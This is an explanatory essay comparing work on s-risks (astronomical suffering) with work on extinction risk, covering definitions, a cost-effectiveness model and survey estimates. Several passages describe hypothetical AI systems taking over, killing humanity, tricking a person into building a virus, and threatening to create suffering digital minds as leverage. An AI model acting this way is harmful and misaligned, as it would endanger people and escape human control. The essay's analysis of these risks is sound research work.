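# The tractability and neglectedness of reducing s-risks compared with extinction risk

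## What are s-risks, and how do they differ from extinction risks?

An s-risk, short for "suffering risk", is a risk that the future will contain suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. An extinction risk is a risk that humanity ceases to exist. People who want to improve the long-run future have to decide how to divide their limited money and time between the two. They have given most of their attention to extinction. A smaller group, with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of effort), thinks that s-risks deserve a larger share. The dispute is partly about moral values, partly about facts, and partly about what "s-risk" means, since writers use the term in at least three senses.

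### Existential risk and extinction risk

Both terms developed alongside a broader one, existential risk. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) classified risks by their scope (how many people they threaten) and their intensity (how badly each person would be affected). He used the new term only for risks that are global in scope and "terminal" in intensity, meaning that they kill their victims or cripple them beyond recovery. By his definition, an existential catastrophe would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

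The second half of that definition includes outcomes in which humanity survives. One of Bostrom's examples is a repressive world government that becomes stable and realises only a small part of the good that an advanced civilisation could have achieved. Extinction risk is therefore only one part of existential risk.

Extinction also needs a careful definition. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, and a species can disappear without any disaster by evolving into another. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) therefore suggests that the event to worry about is the "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Under this definition, our replacement by intelligent machines with feelings would not count. A simpler definition is the end of humanity, whatever comes after it. This definition suits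 a comparison with s-risks better, because whatever comes after humanity may suffer. 80,000 Hours' *S-risks* points out that an AI system could wipe out humanity, carry on developing technology, and still do terrible things to animals or digital minds.

Bostrom acknowledged that calling extinction a disaster depends on the value judgement that existing is not worse than not existing. He granted that if this were false, humanity choosing to stop reproducing would not be an existential disaster. People who study s-risks take more seriously than he did the possibility that, at least in some futures, existing would be worse.

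### Three senses of "s-risk"

Max Daniel gave a widely used definition of s-risks in a talk to an effective altruism conference. The text of the talk is *S-risks* (2017), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that concentrates on s-risks and was then called the Foundational Research Institute. Daniel extended both dimensions of Bostrom's grid, taking scope from all human generations to all sentient life in the universe, and severity from death to fates worse than death. His real-life example of such a fate was the battery hen, whose life he thought was so bad that it would be better not to bring her into existence. S-risks are at the extreme of both dimensions. The suffering has to be severe, and there has to be far more of it, across the cosmos, than there has been in Earth's whole history.

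A large enough future can meet this standard without being a bad future. Lukas Gloor, who used to work at the Center, made this point in a comment on *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, a post that maps how these terms overlap. In a galaxy-wide utopia, people might still get occasional headaches. Calling that an s-risk suggests that somebody ought to prevent the whole utopia, which was never the intention and which put readers off. Daniel's word "severe" might exclude the headaches, but it would not exclude a utopia with very rare cases of agony if the population were large enough. Gloor also worried that s-risks in general look unimportant when the label covers risks that even the people most concerned about suffering would not work on.

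The Center on Long-Term Risk now prefers a relative definition of s-risks. Its *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Gloor, defines an s-risk as a risk of suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means "significant relative to expected future suffering". This wording probably dates from a later edit. "Expected" suffering is the average over all possible futures, weighted by probability. DiGiovanni explains in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that this average includes only suffering over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control.

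The two definitions can differ widely. Suppose, for illustration, that the suffering we expect and could influence is a trillion times all the suffering in Earth's history. An event that caused a thousand times Earth's historical total would easily be an s-risk under Daniel's definition, but not under the relative one, because it would be only a billionth of the suffering we expect and could influence.

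In everyday use the term is often stricter than either definition. 80,000 Hours observe that people who talk about s-risks frequently mean outcomes worse than human extinction. The other definitions compare one quantity of suffering with another, whereas this one requires judging whether the bad in a future outweighs the good. Two people who agree on every fact about a future can therefore disagree about whether it qualifies. The choice of definition also greatly affects the probability. 80,000 Hours consider s-risks quite likely in the loose sense of vast future suffering, but much less likely than extinction in the strict sense.

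### When an s-risk is not an existential risk

Althaus and Gloor give an example of an s-risk that is not an existential risk. Suppose an event creates 10²⁵ unhappy individuals in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. They count the event as an s-risk despite the happy majority, because their definition compares suffering only with other suffering. They do not count it as an existential risk, because there are still ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one and humanity has lost hardly any of its potential. They accept that it has lost some potential in a weak sense, since the future would have been even better if the 10²⁵ had been happy too.

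Whether that future is good depends on what Althaus and Gloor call an exchange rate, which is how much happiness a moral view requires to outweigh a given amount of suffering. If the happy and unhappy lives are equally intense and long, someone who requires one unit of happiness for each unit of suffering, or even a thousand, will think this future splendid. Only someone who requires more than ten billion will judge it worse than an empty universe. Any claim that the future will hold "more happiness than suffering" also depends on an exchange rate, because there is no neutral scale for adding up the two.

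Suffering-focused moral views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. DiGiovanni describes some on which suffering weighs more, so an act that adds suffering is acceptable only if it produces a much larger amount of good. On others, such as negative utilitarianism, no amount of happiness can make up for some forms of suffering. He also discusses a milder view, the Asymmetry, which holds that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry can still care as much about making existing people happy as about relieving their pain. Classical utilitarians reject these views and give happiness and suffering equal weight.

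These views change what counts as a catastrophe and how s-risks overlap with existential risks. Greaves notes that people who put a very strong priority on suffering are less likely to think premature extinction is bad. Daniel introduced s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, but allowed an exception. If a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, some people would think humanity had fulfilled its potential, and for them the s-risk would not be an existential risk. According to *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, it is a mistake to treat s-risks either as a subset of existential risks or as entirely separate from them. On a sufficiently suffering-focused ethics, almost any future that still contains suffering might be an existential catastrophe.

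A toy example from Daniel shows how s-risks differ from extinction risks. Suppose engineers could guarantee that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would shut itself down after a thousand years. This would do little to prevent extinction, since a hostile system would have plenty of time to kill everyone, but it would rule out the s-risks in which the same system causes suffering for millions of years.

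### How s-risks could come about

In *A typology of s-risks* (2018), Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering divides s-risks by how the suffering would arise. The first type is the incidental s-risk, where suffering is a side effect of something else that an agent wants. In DiGiovanni's example, a spacefaring civilisation wants to know what kinds of rival it might meet, so it simulates the evolution of life on other planets in such detail that the simulated animals really feel hunger and injury. Nobody wants them to suffer, but the civilisation leaves the suffering in because removing it would take effort and make the forecasts less accurate.

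Factory farming is the usual precedent for s-risks because it comes from demand for cheap meat, not from malice. DiGiovanni puts the number of land animals killed for meat at about 70 billion a year by 2020. But Baumann does not class factory farming as an s-risk, since an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude.

Agential s-risks are those in which someone intends harm, whether out of sadism, hatred or strategy. For example, two powerful AI systems might be in conflict over resources when only one of them cares about suffering. The other could threaten to create enormous numbers of suffering minds unless its rival gives in. If the rival refuses and the threat was not a bluff, the suffering happens, although neither system valued it for its own sake. Daniel therefore treated conflict as a separate route from evil intent, while Baumann groups the two together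 because the harm is deliberate in both cases.

Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. The standard scenario is that animals on a great many planets live as most wild animals on Earth do, with hunger, disease and predators. Baumann finds this type less worrying than the others because astronomers have seen no sign of alien life and he knows of little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering. DiGiovanni is less ready to dismiss it, because the Milky Way may have billions of planets that could sustain life, and the apparent absence of intelligent aliens does not show that those planets have no sentient animals. If humans spread wildlife to other planets while making them habitable, Baumann would class the result as an incidental s-risk.

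He offers these scenarios as informed guesses and warns that they might make up only a small fraction of s-risks, and that most s-risks may be ones nobody has thought of yet.

Artificial sentience (the capacity of a machine or program to have experiences) and space settlement often feature in s-risk scenarios, mainly because of the scale they make possible. Earth can support only a limited number of animals. Baumann (2017) notes that the observable universe has more stars than Earth has grains of sand, and a civilisation with access to even a small fraction of them could support unprecedented populations. Digital minds could multiply quickly because software is easy to copy. They might also get little protection. Baumann expects them to be economically useful and hard to empathise with, and science has no reliable way to detect sentience in systems very unlike human brains. Daniel adds that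 the first sentient programs might be unable to use language to complain.

How seriously to take these scenarios therefore depends on whether computers can be sentient, an unsettled question in the philosophy of mind. Daniel says that most contemporary views allow artificial sentience in principle, while DiGiovanni calls the idea philosophically controversial. If computers cannot feel anything, the scenarios involving simulations and threatened digital minds are not s-risks, and the remaining s-risks concern people and animals. Extinction risks depend much less on such assumptions. A large asteroid or an engineered virus, both on Bostrom's list, could end humanity without sentient machines or settlements in space.

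### Why the worst risks do not automatically come first

The case for working on s-risks usually starts from longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future are among the things that matter most. DiGiovanni separates longtermism into a moral claim and a practical one. The moral claim is that future beings count morally and may be the large majority of all beings who do. The practical claim is that people today can predictably make things better for them. Critics reply that the consequences of any present action become impossible to foresee over such long periods. Many arguments for preventing extinction also make both claims. But people who reject longtermism still have a reason to prevent extinction in the near future, because it would kill everyone now alive. They have much less reason to work on s-risks, which mostly lie in the distant future.

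Daniel argues that even if s-risks are the worst risks, preventing them is not necessarily the best thing to do, because that also depends on probability, tractability and neglectedness. He rejects an argument that may tempt longtermists, though he does not attribute it to anyone: the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks; s-risks are the worst risks; therefore the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks. He accepts the second premise because he defines s-risks as the worst in scope and severity. He thinks the first premise, taken as a claim about where effort does the most good, fails on nearly any moral view. Someone might instead hold it as a pure value judgement that the worst outcomes deserve special priority whatever else is true, but Daniel doubts that values alone could support the argument.

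Tractability is the share of a problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem receives now and is expected to receive in the future. Working on s-risks would be pointless, however terrible they were, if their probability were zero or nobody could affect them. The choice between working on s-risks and working on extinction risks depends on marginal value, the good that the next unit of money or work would do. The scope and severity of a catastrophe are not enough to determine that value.

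## How can work on the two kinds of risk be compared?

Nobody can count the catastrophes that a donation has prevented, so any figure for the marginal value of work on s-risks or extinction risks is an estimate. The usual method is to split the estimate into parts that are easier to judge separately. The best-known split is in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. The framework builds on earlier work by Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

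### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The split has three factors, and each is a ratio:

- Scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra dollar, because the percentage solved and the percentage increase each appear once as a numerator and once as a denominator, and so cancel. In an invented field with a budget of $10 million, an extra $100,000 is a 1% increase. If a 1% increase solves 0.01% of the problem, and solving 1% of the problem saves 1,000 lives, the extra $100,000 saves ten lives.

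80,000 Hours call tractability "solvability". They scored it qualitatively until *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* redefined it as the share of a problem that doubling resources would solve. Two points on each factor's score represent a tenfold difference, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the factors. The scores are rough, and 80,000 Hours are reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another only when its total is at least four points higher, a hundredfold difference.

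The factors must all describe the same problem, and narrow problems tend to rate as more pressing than broad ones. Malaria, for example, will look more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an unusually promising part of it. Comparing one well-chosen kind of s-risk with all extinction risk would likewise favour s-risks unfairly.

Resources are also hard to count. 80,000 Hours usually count only direct effort, meaning work by people consciously trying to solve the problem. Indirect effort can matter more. For example, they think most progress against ageing has probably come from biomedical research with other aims. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at about 1,000, and some of their work may lower s-risks without being counted in any s-risk budget. The framework accounts for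 indirect effort under tractability, because doubling a small direct budget will solve less of the problem if other people have already tried many of the promising ideas.

### Why each doubling might achieve the same amount

The identity is true by definition. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* notes that it therefore cannot guide future work without a further assumption. The usual assumption is that tractability stays constant as a field grows, so each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. Total progress then rises with the logarithm of resources, and the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. If one field has 100 times as much money as another of equal scale and tractability, an extra dollar in the better-funded field does a hundredth as much good.

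Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argued that fields containing many separate problems should have roughly logarithmic returns. Suppose a field has about the same number of problems costing $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million to solve, and the expensive ones are no more valuable than the cheap ones. Researchers who start with the cheapest problems will pay ten times as much for each new batch and get the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt found a similar pattern when researchers always pick the problem with the best ratio of benefit to cost, and when they work on every problem at once, although returns fell more slowly in the second case. His argument does not cover fields in which one discovery is worth far more than all the others.

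The total number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line while spending on drug research has grown exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. Cotton-Barratt admits that running out of easy discoveries may not fully explain this. He later found that Nicholas Rescher had proposed the same law in 1978, after observing that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources for science grow exponentially.

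Cotton-Barratt expects the law to break down at the beginning and end of a field, which matters here because s-risk research is young. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that counted the first-rate contributors to scientific fields. In mature fields their number rose with the logarithm of all contributors, but in new fields it rose with the square root. Square-root returns diminish more slowly than logarithmic ones. With 100 times as much money, the next dollar achieves a tenth as much, compared with a hundredth under logarithmic returns. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy treated returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but modelled those of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, with a gentler curve, on which a hundredfold increase in spending reduces the value of the next dollar by a factor of only about 5.6.

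Not all work is spread over many small problems. Finding a way to stop AI systems from carrying out threats, for example, might be one large problem that stays unsolved until somebody cracks it. Cotton-Barratt models such a problem as having a threshold: it remains wholly unsolved until total resources reach some amount, and nobody knows that amount even to the nearest factor of ten. Suppose the threshold lies somewhere between x and y, and each order of magnitude in that range is equally likely. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is then

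log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x).

If x is $1 million and y is $1 billion, the chance of success is one in three by the time $10 million has been spent and two in three by $100 million. Any doubling of spending within the range adds ten percentage points to the chance of success. So logarithmic returns can describe our expectations about a problem even when the solution will come all at once. If $10 million has been spent without success, the lower part of the range is ruled out, and the next doubling has a 15% chance of success.

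*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) gives the value of an extra dollar as kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is the money already spent, and k measures how soluble the problem is. These correspond to scale, neglectedness and tractability, although Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce them. The formula is for solutions, such as a vaccine, that keep producing benefits once they exist. A way to prevent a catastrophe is worthless if it arrives after the catastrophe, so for s-risks and extinction risks the relevant quantity is how much the extra dollar raises the chance of finding a solution in time.

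### How much can tractability vary?

Cotton-Barratt's model suggests that tractability may vary less between problems than scale or neglectedness does. Suppose two problems are equally likely to be solved eventually, but solving one could cost up to 100 times current spending and solving the other up to 10,000 times. The second multiple is 100 times higher, but the second problem is still half as tractable as the first, because his formula divides by the logarithm of that multiple.

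Thomas Kwa took this further in a 2022 post, listed as further reading on the EA Forum's *Tractability* page, where he argued that most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability. In his baseline, doubling the resources gives a 10% chance of solving a problem. A problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, or 1,000 times the resources, for the same chance. Kwa thought that 1,000 times the resources would give humanity a much better chance than that at most solvable problems, including proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. A single doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but big neglected problems of that kind are rare. Most problems therefore have between about a 1% and a 100% chance of being solved per doubling. A difference in tractability is then unlikely to make up for one problem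 being 300 times larger than another.

Kwa allowed for exceptions where a problem is impossible to solve, where there is no plan for attacking it, or where returns depart sharply from the logarithmic pattern. Much of the disagreement about s-risks is over whether these exceptions apply to them. Someone who thinks that nobody today can predictably affect a conflict between AI systems centuries from now will say that there is no plan, and Kwa's range is not evidence against that view. Even within the range, a difference of ten or twenty times is ordinary and can change which kind of risk should get the next dollar.

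### Where the factors mislead

People often estimate an average for each factor and then multiply the averages. This works only if the factors are independent, as *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* shows with two puzzles. One puzzle pays $1,000 but is almost impossible to solve in an hour, with less than a 0.1% chance. The other pays $1 and is almost certain to yield. A coin toss decides which puzzle you get. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about a half, so multiplying them suggests that an hour's work is worth $250. It is really worth less than $1, because the large prize comes with the hopeless puzzle. (The post prints both the $500 and the $250 ten times too high, which makes no difference to its point.)

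Neglectedness and tractability may also be linked. 80,000 Hours warns that neglect is a good sign only if people have neglected the problem for bad reasons, such as not valuing future generations. If capable people have looked at a problem and found nothing useful to do, its small budget is evidence that extra money will not achieve much.

Returns can also rise at first. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with a predictable part costing 1,000 units and a part of unknown difficulty. Spending less than 1,000 units has no chance of completing it. The same may be true of a field with a handful of researchers if it first has to train people and agree on what it is studying. The logarithmic formula can overstate the value of early spending in such a field, because the value it gives to the next dollar grows without limit as current spending approaches zero. 80,000 Hours therefore assume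 that at least $1 million a year is going towards a problem unless a thorough search has shown otherwise. They think increasing returns are more likely within organisations than across whole problem areas, and add that early work has the extra benefit of showing how tractable a problem is.

Work can also backfire. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk about research at the think tank Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck (2024) separates the chance that a project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good or bad, and the size of a good or bad effect. In a scenario from her colleague Laura Duffy, a project has a 20% chance of affecting the risk at all, and any effect has a 55% chance of being good. Duffy assumed that a bad effect would be smaller than a good one. If the two were equally large, the expected reduction in risk would be 2% of the reduction from success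 (20% of the difference between 55% and 45%), and it would be zero if the 55% were also lowered to 50%. Clatterbuck found that backfire matters most for projects with modest potential, because a project that could reduce a risk by a very large amount can be worthwhile despite a decent chance of doing harm.

### A model with three outcomes

A simple model puts s-risks and extinction on the same scale. Suppose the long-run future has only three possible outcomes: extinction, worth 0; a good future, worth 1; and an s-risk outcome, worth −ws. Here s is the amount of suffering in the s-risk outcome relative to the value of the good future, and w is the exchange rate, in units of happiness per unit of suffering. Because −ws is below zero, the s-risk outcome is an s-risk in the strict sense of an outcome worse than extinction.

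Only the product ws matters. It equals 10 if the s-risk outcome contains ten times as much suffering as the good future contains value and the exchange rate w is 1, or if the two amounts are equal and w is 10. No finite w can represent the view that some suffering is beyond any compensation.

If someone cuts the probability of an s-risk outcome by a small amount d, and that probability moves to the good future, the gain is

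d(1 + ws).

Preventing extinction does not guarantee a good future, because humanity might survive and then bring about an s-risk outcome. Let q be the chance of such an outcome given survival. Cutting the probability of extinction by d gains

d[(1 − q) − qws].

The expression in brackets is the average value of surviving. It is close to 1 when q and ws are small, and it can become negative when they are large.

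In an invented example, the chance of extinction is 10% and the chance of an s-risk outcome is 0.1%, which makes q about 0.11%. Work on extinction has $1 billion, 100 times the $10 million for s-risks. Each doubling of either budget removes 1% of the risk it addresses. Doubling the extinction budget would therefore cost $1 billion and lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Clatterbuck says that researchers in surveys typically estimate that effective projects lower it by 0.001 to 0.1 percentage points per billion dollars.

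An extra $100,000 would raise the s-risk budget by 1% but the extinction budget by only 0.01%. Extinction is 100 times more likely, which offsets this difference, so the donation would cut either probability by about 1.4 in ten million. The comparison then depends on the stakes. If ws is 1, averting an s-risk outcome gains 2 and preventing extinction gains very nearly 1, so s-risk work is about twice as valuable. If ws is 10, it is about 11 times as valuable.

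Suppose instead that doubling the s-risk budget removes only 0.1% of the risk, so that s-risk work is ten times less tractable. If ws is 1, the ratio falls to 0.2, which makes extinction work five times better. If ws is 10, it falls to 1.1, and the two are almost equal. By 80,000 Hours' rule of thumb, all four ratios are close calls, since none is near a factor of 100.

These ratios also apply only to small donations. A $10 million gift to s-risk work would double its budget and use up some of the best opportunities. It would do about 1.4 times as much good as the same gift to extinction work if ws is 1, and 7.8 times as much if ws is 10. If donors kept adding money to s-risk work while the extinction budget stayed at $1 billion, an extra dollar would become equally valuable in both fields once the s-risk budget reached roughly $20 million in the first case or $110 million in the second.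 Most of the money could therefore still go to extinction work even if an extra dollar now does much more good in s-risk work.

### What the model takes for granted

The table shows how many times more valuable the next dollar is when spent on reducing s-risks than on reducing extinction risk, under different assumptions. A figure below 1 means the dollar is better spent on extinction risk.

| Change to the worked case | ws = 1 | ws = 10 |
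|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.0 | 11 |
| S-risk work is ten times less tractable | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Averted s-risks leave an empty universe | 1.0 | 10 |
| Averted s-risks keep half their suffering | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| One extinction in ten leads to an s-risk outcome, which s-risk work cannot prevent | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| One extinction in ten leads to an s-risk outcome, which s-risk work can also prevent | 11 | 56 |
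| Returns fall on the gentler curve used for GiveWell | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The worked case assumes that a good future replaces every averted s-risk. That may be too generous, since removing the worst feature of a future does not make the rest of it good. If the future that replaces the s-risk is worth v, the gain is d(v + ws). An empty universe has a v of 0, which halves the gain when ws is 1 but hardly changes it when ws is 10. The more the case for s-risk work rests on how bad the suffering is, the less it depends on what replaces it. Work that removes only half of the suffering from a terrible future loses more of the gain, because the other half remains.

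The comparison also depends on how s-risks are defined. A good future that contains an s-risk only in the loose sense is worth 1 − ws, and averting its suffering gains only dws. In Althaus and Gloor's example, ws is one ten-billionth at a one-to-one exchange rate. Combining the probability of s-risks under the loose definition with their badness under the strict one therefore greatly exaggerates the case for working on them.

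The model also assumes that s-risks need human survival. This fails if extinction leaves behind a hostile AI system or some other source of astronomical suffering. Let r be the chance of an s-risk outcome given extinction. Preventing extinction by d now gains

d[(1 − q) + (r − q)ws].

If r equals q, suffering is equally likely with or without extinction, so it doesn't affect the value of preventing extinction. If r is greater than q, preventing extinction also reduces s-risks. With r at 10% and ws at 10, extinction work becomes about twice as valuable. How this changes the comparison depends on whether s-risk work can also reduce the suffering that follows extinction. If it can, s-risk work gains far more value than extinction work does, but largely because the total probability of an s-risk outcome has risen from 0.1% to 1.1%.

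Much of the advantage of s-risk work in the worked case comes from its neglect, and so depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns. The table's last row instead assumes that the first dollar removes the same share of either risk and that returns then follow the gentler curve. Under these assumptions, a hundredfold difference in budgets favours s-risk work by a factor of only 5.6, and extinction work comes out ahead even when ws is 10. The choice of curve matters as much as a tenfold difference in tractability, and there is little evidence on how returns behave in very small fields.

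Averages can mislead in this model, just as they do with the puzzles. Suppose that half of the s-risk probability lies in scenarios that nobody can influence, where ws is 19, and the other half in scenarios that are twice as tractable as in the worked case, where ws is 1. The average ws is still 10 and the average tractability is unchanged, so multiplying the averages still gives 11 to 1. But all the progress comes in the milder scenarios, so the true advantage is about 2 to 1.

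## How likely are s-risks compared with extinction?

The answer depends first on how s-risks are defined. If they include any future with vast suffering, they may well be more likely than extinction, because a large enough population would suffice. A future with a million times as many sentient lives as Earth has ever had, and a hundred-thousandth as much suffering in the average life, would still contain ten times as much suffering as Earth has had. If s-risks include only outcomes worse than extinction, the suffering must also outweigh whatever is good in the same future. The usual guess is that this is much less likely than extinction.

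### Estimates of s-risk

Very few people have published estimates of how likely s-risks are. 80,000 Hours guesses that the chance of outcomes worse than extinction is "very low, much lower than risks of human extinction", and gives this as one reason for focusing on extinction. It adds that the chance is hard to know because so few people study s-risks.

Daniel was less reassuring in his 2017 talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, where he argued that s-risks are "not much more unlikely than AI-related extinction risk". But he counted severe suffering on a cosmic scale as an s-risk even if the good in the same future outweighed it, and he compared s-risks only with extinction caused by AI. His judgement and that of 80,000 Hours can therefore both be true.

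A few people have also offered guesses in online discussions. One advocate of s-risk work put the chance that several advanced AI systems emerge together, rather than a single dominant one, at about 90%, and guessed that s-risks are 1–10% as likely as that. This gives a probability of roughly 1% to 9%, which the advocate widened to 0.1% to 10%. Even this advocate thought extinction somewhat more likely. When somebody asked AI safety researchers online in 2025 for an order-of-magnitude estimate, the main reply described how s-risks might happen but gave no number.

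| Who and when | What they judged | Judgement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, undated | Vastly more suffering than Earth has seen | A real possibility; at least some future suffering is very likely | Many more individuals living varied lives |
| 80,000 Hours, undated | Outcomes worse than human extinction | Very low, and much lower than extinction | A guess |
| Daniel, 2017 | Severe suffering on a cosmic scale | Not much less likely than extinction from AI | Shared technologies and several possible routes |
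| An advocate of s-risk work, online | A lasting dystopia around the arrival of superintelligence | 0.1% to 10% | A guess that starts from the chance of several AI systems |
| A reply to an online question, 2025 | AI outcomes worse than death | Many in the field think them far less likely than extinction or success | An impression of other people's views |

Only Daniel gives a developed argument for his entry. He says that worrying about s-risks doesn't require assuming any technology beyond those that people worried about AI already discuss, so the burden of proof is on anyone who fears extinction from AI but dismisses s-risks.

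S-risks and extinction from AI can share causes without being equally likely. To kill everyone, an AI system needs the ability and a reason. To cause astronomical suffering through digital minds, it also requires that computers can feel, that the system runs minds of the kind that suffer, and that it runs enormous numbers of them. If each of these three conditions has a 50% chance given the ones before it, suffering by this route is an eighth as likely as the AI takeover it starts from. But some s-risks do not need a takeover. People in full control of their AI systems could create digital minds and treat them badly. Daniel's argument is a good reason not to dismiss s-risks, but it does not show that they are "not much more unlikely" than extinction from AI.

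### Estimates of extinction

There are many more estimates of extinction risk than of s-risks, though the best-known ones also cover other outcomes. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and explains its method in an *FAQ*. In one question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

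A Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports the results of the latest survey round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied. They think the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it was drawn from.

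Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asks about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, rather than about extinction. Its panel answered in May and June 2026 for both slow AI progress, where AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. An earlier tournament run by the same institute put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

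Some individual researchers give higher figures over shorter periods. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but adds that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

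| Source of the estimate | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Earlier forecasting tournament (IDM) | Extinction from AI this century | About 3% |
| Expert panel, slow AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% |
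| Expert panel, rapid AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | Median 10% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 (L.A. Times) | Extinction from AI within a decade | Over 10% |
| Hinton, September 2026 (International Business Times) | AI killing all humans within a decade | 10% "not unreasonable" |

These figures agree less than the recurrence of 10% suggests. A forecaster should give a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people at least as high a probability as rapid extinction, since extinction would also kill more than 10%. The panel's 2% and 10% are therefore closer to upper limits on the probability of extinction than to estimates of it. The researchers' 10% includes outcomes in which humans survive but are disempowered. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of "doom" from well-known people, ranging from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. These estimates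 have the same problem because, as the paper notes, "doom" may refer to existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment.

The researchers' 10% covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so comparing it with a guess about s-risks can count some of the same futures on both sides. For example, if a permanent dictatorship run with AI fills the galaxy with misery, one person may count it under "extinction or disempowerment" and another under "s-risk".

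### Would an AI takeover kill everyone?

How much of the 10% is extinction depends largely on what an AI system would do after taking power. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, thinks the most likely result of building superhuman AI is that everyone dies. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports both his view and that of sceptics. One proposed way an AI system could kill everyone is with an engineered virus, which it might trick a human into making. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor who also trained in microbiology, replies that building such a virus takes many steps in the right order, and that one error would probably ruin the result.

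*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction, because people live all over the world and some depend little on modern infrastructure. An attack or other process that wrecked global institutions would cause extinction only if it also led to the deaths of any survivors. The argument does not rule out a process that causes extinction without civilisation collapsing first.

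A superintelligent system could probably hunt down survivors, but some people who study AI risk doubt that it would choose to. Humanity uses less than a ten-trillionth of the Sun's energy output, so a system that controlled the solar system could keep people alive while giving up almost none of its resources. A slight attachment to humans, a promise made during the takeover or curiosity might be reason enough. However, the system might kill everyone early on, while people could still threaten it, or cover the Earth with machinery without caring whether this killed people.

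One informal estimate from this debate is that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing literal extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. If the researchers' median of 10% referred entirely to AI takeovers, the extinction risk would be 2.5%, close to the tournament's 3%. The agreement may be a coincidence, but the calculation shows that separating extinction from disempowerment can easily change the figure fourfold.

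A takeover that leaves survivors is not necessarily an s-risk. Eight billion miserable people would be a horror, but far short of astronomical suffering unless their numbers grew enormously or the misery lasted a very long time. Therefore, if this argument makes extinction less likely, most of that probability does not shift to s-risks.

### Many routes, each unlikely

S-risks could come about by accident, through conflict, through deliberate cruelty, or in ways nobody has imagined. Even if each route is unlikely, the chance that at least one leads to disaster could be considerable. The more the routes overlap, the lower that chance is.

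A study of other AI risks shows how much overlap affects their combined probability. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe on current trends. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance, adding them would give an impossible 180%. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if the same disaster would count under all 18 headings. The researchers warned against combining the figures because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

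If there are ten routes to an s-risk, each with a 1% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens can be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

| How the ten routes are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 10% |
| Each is independent of the others | 9.6% |
| All need a shared condition with a 20% chance, and each then has a 5% chance | 8.0% |
| All need a shared condition with a 2% chance, and each then has a 50% chance | 2.0% |
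| They all happen or none does | 1% |

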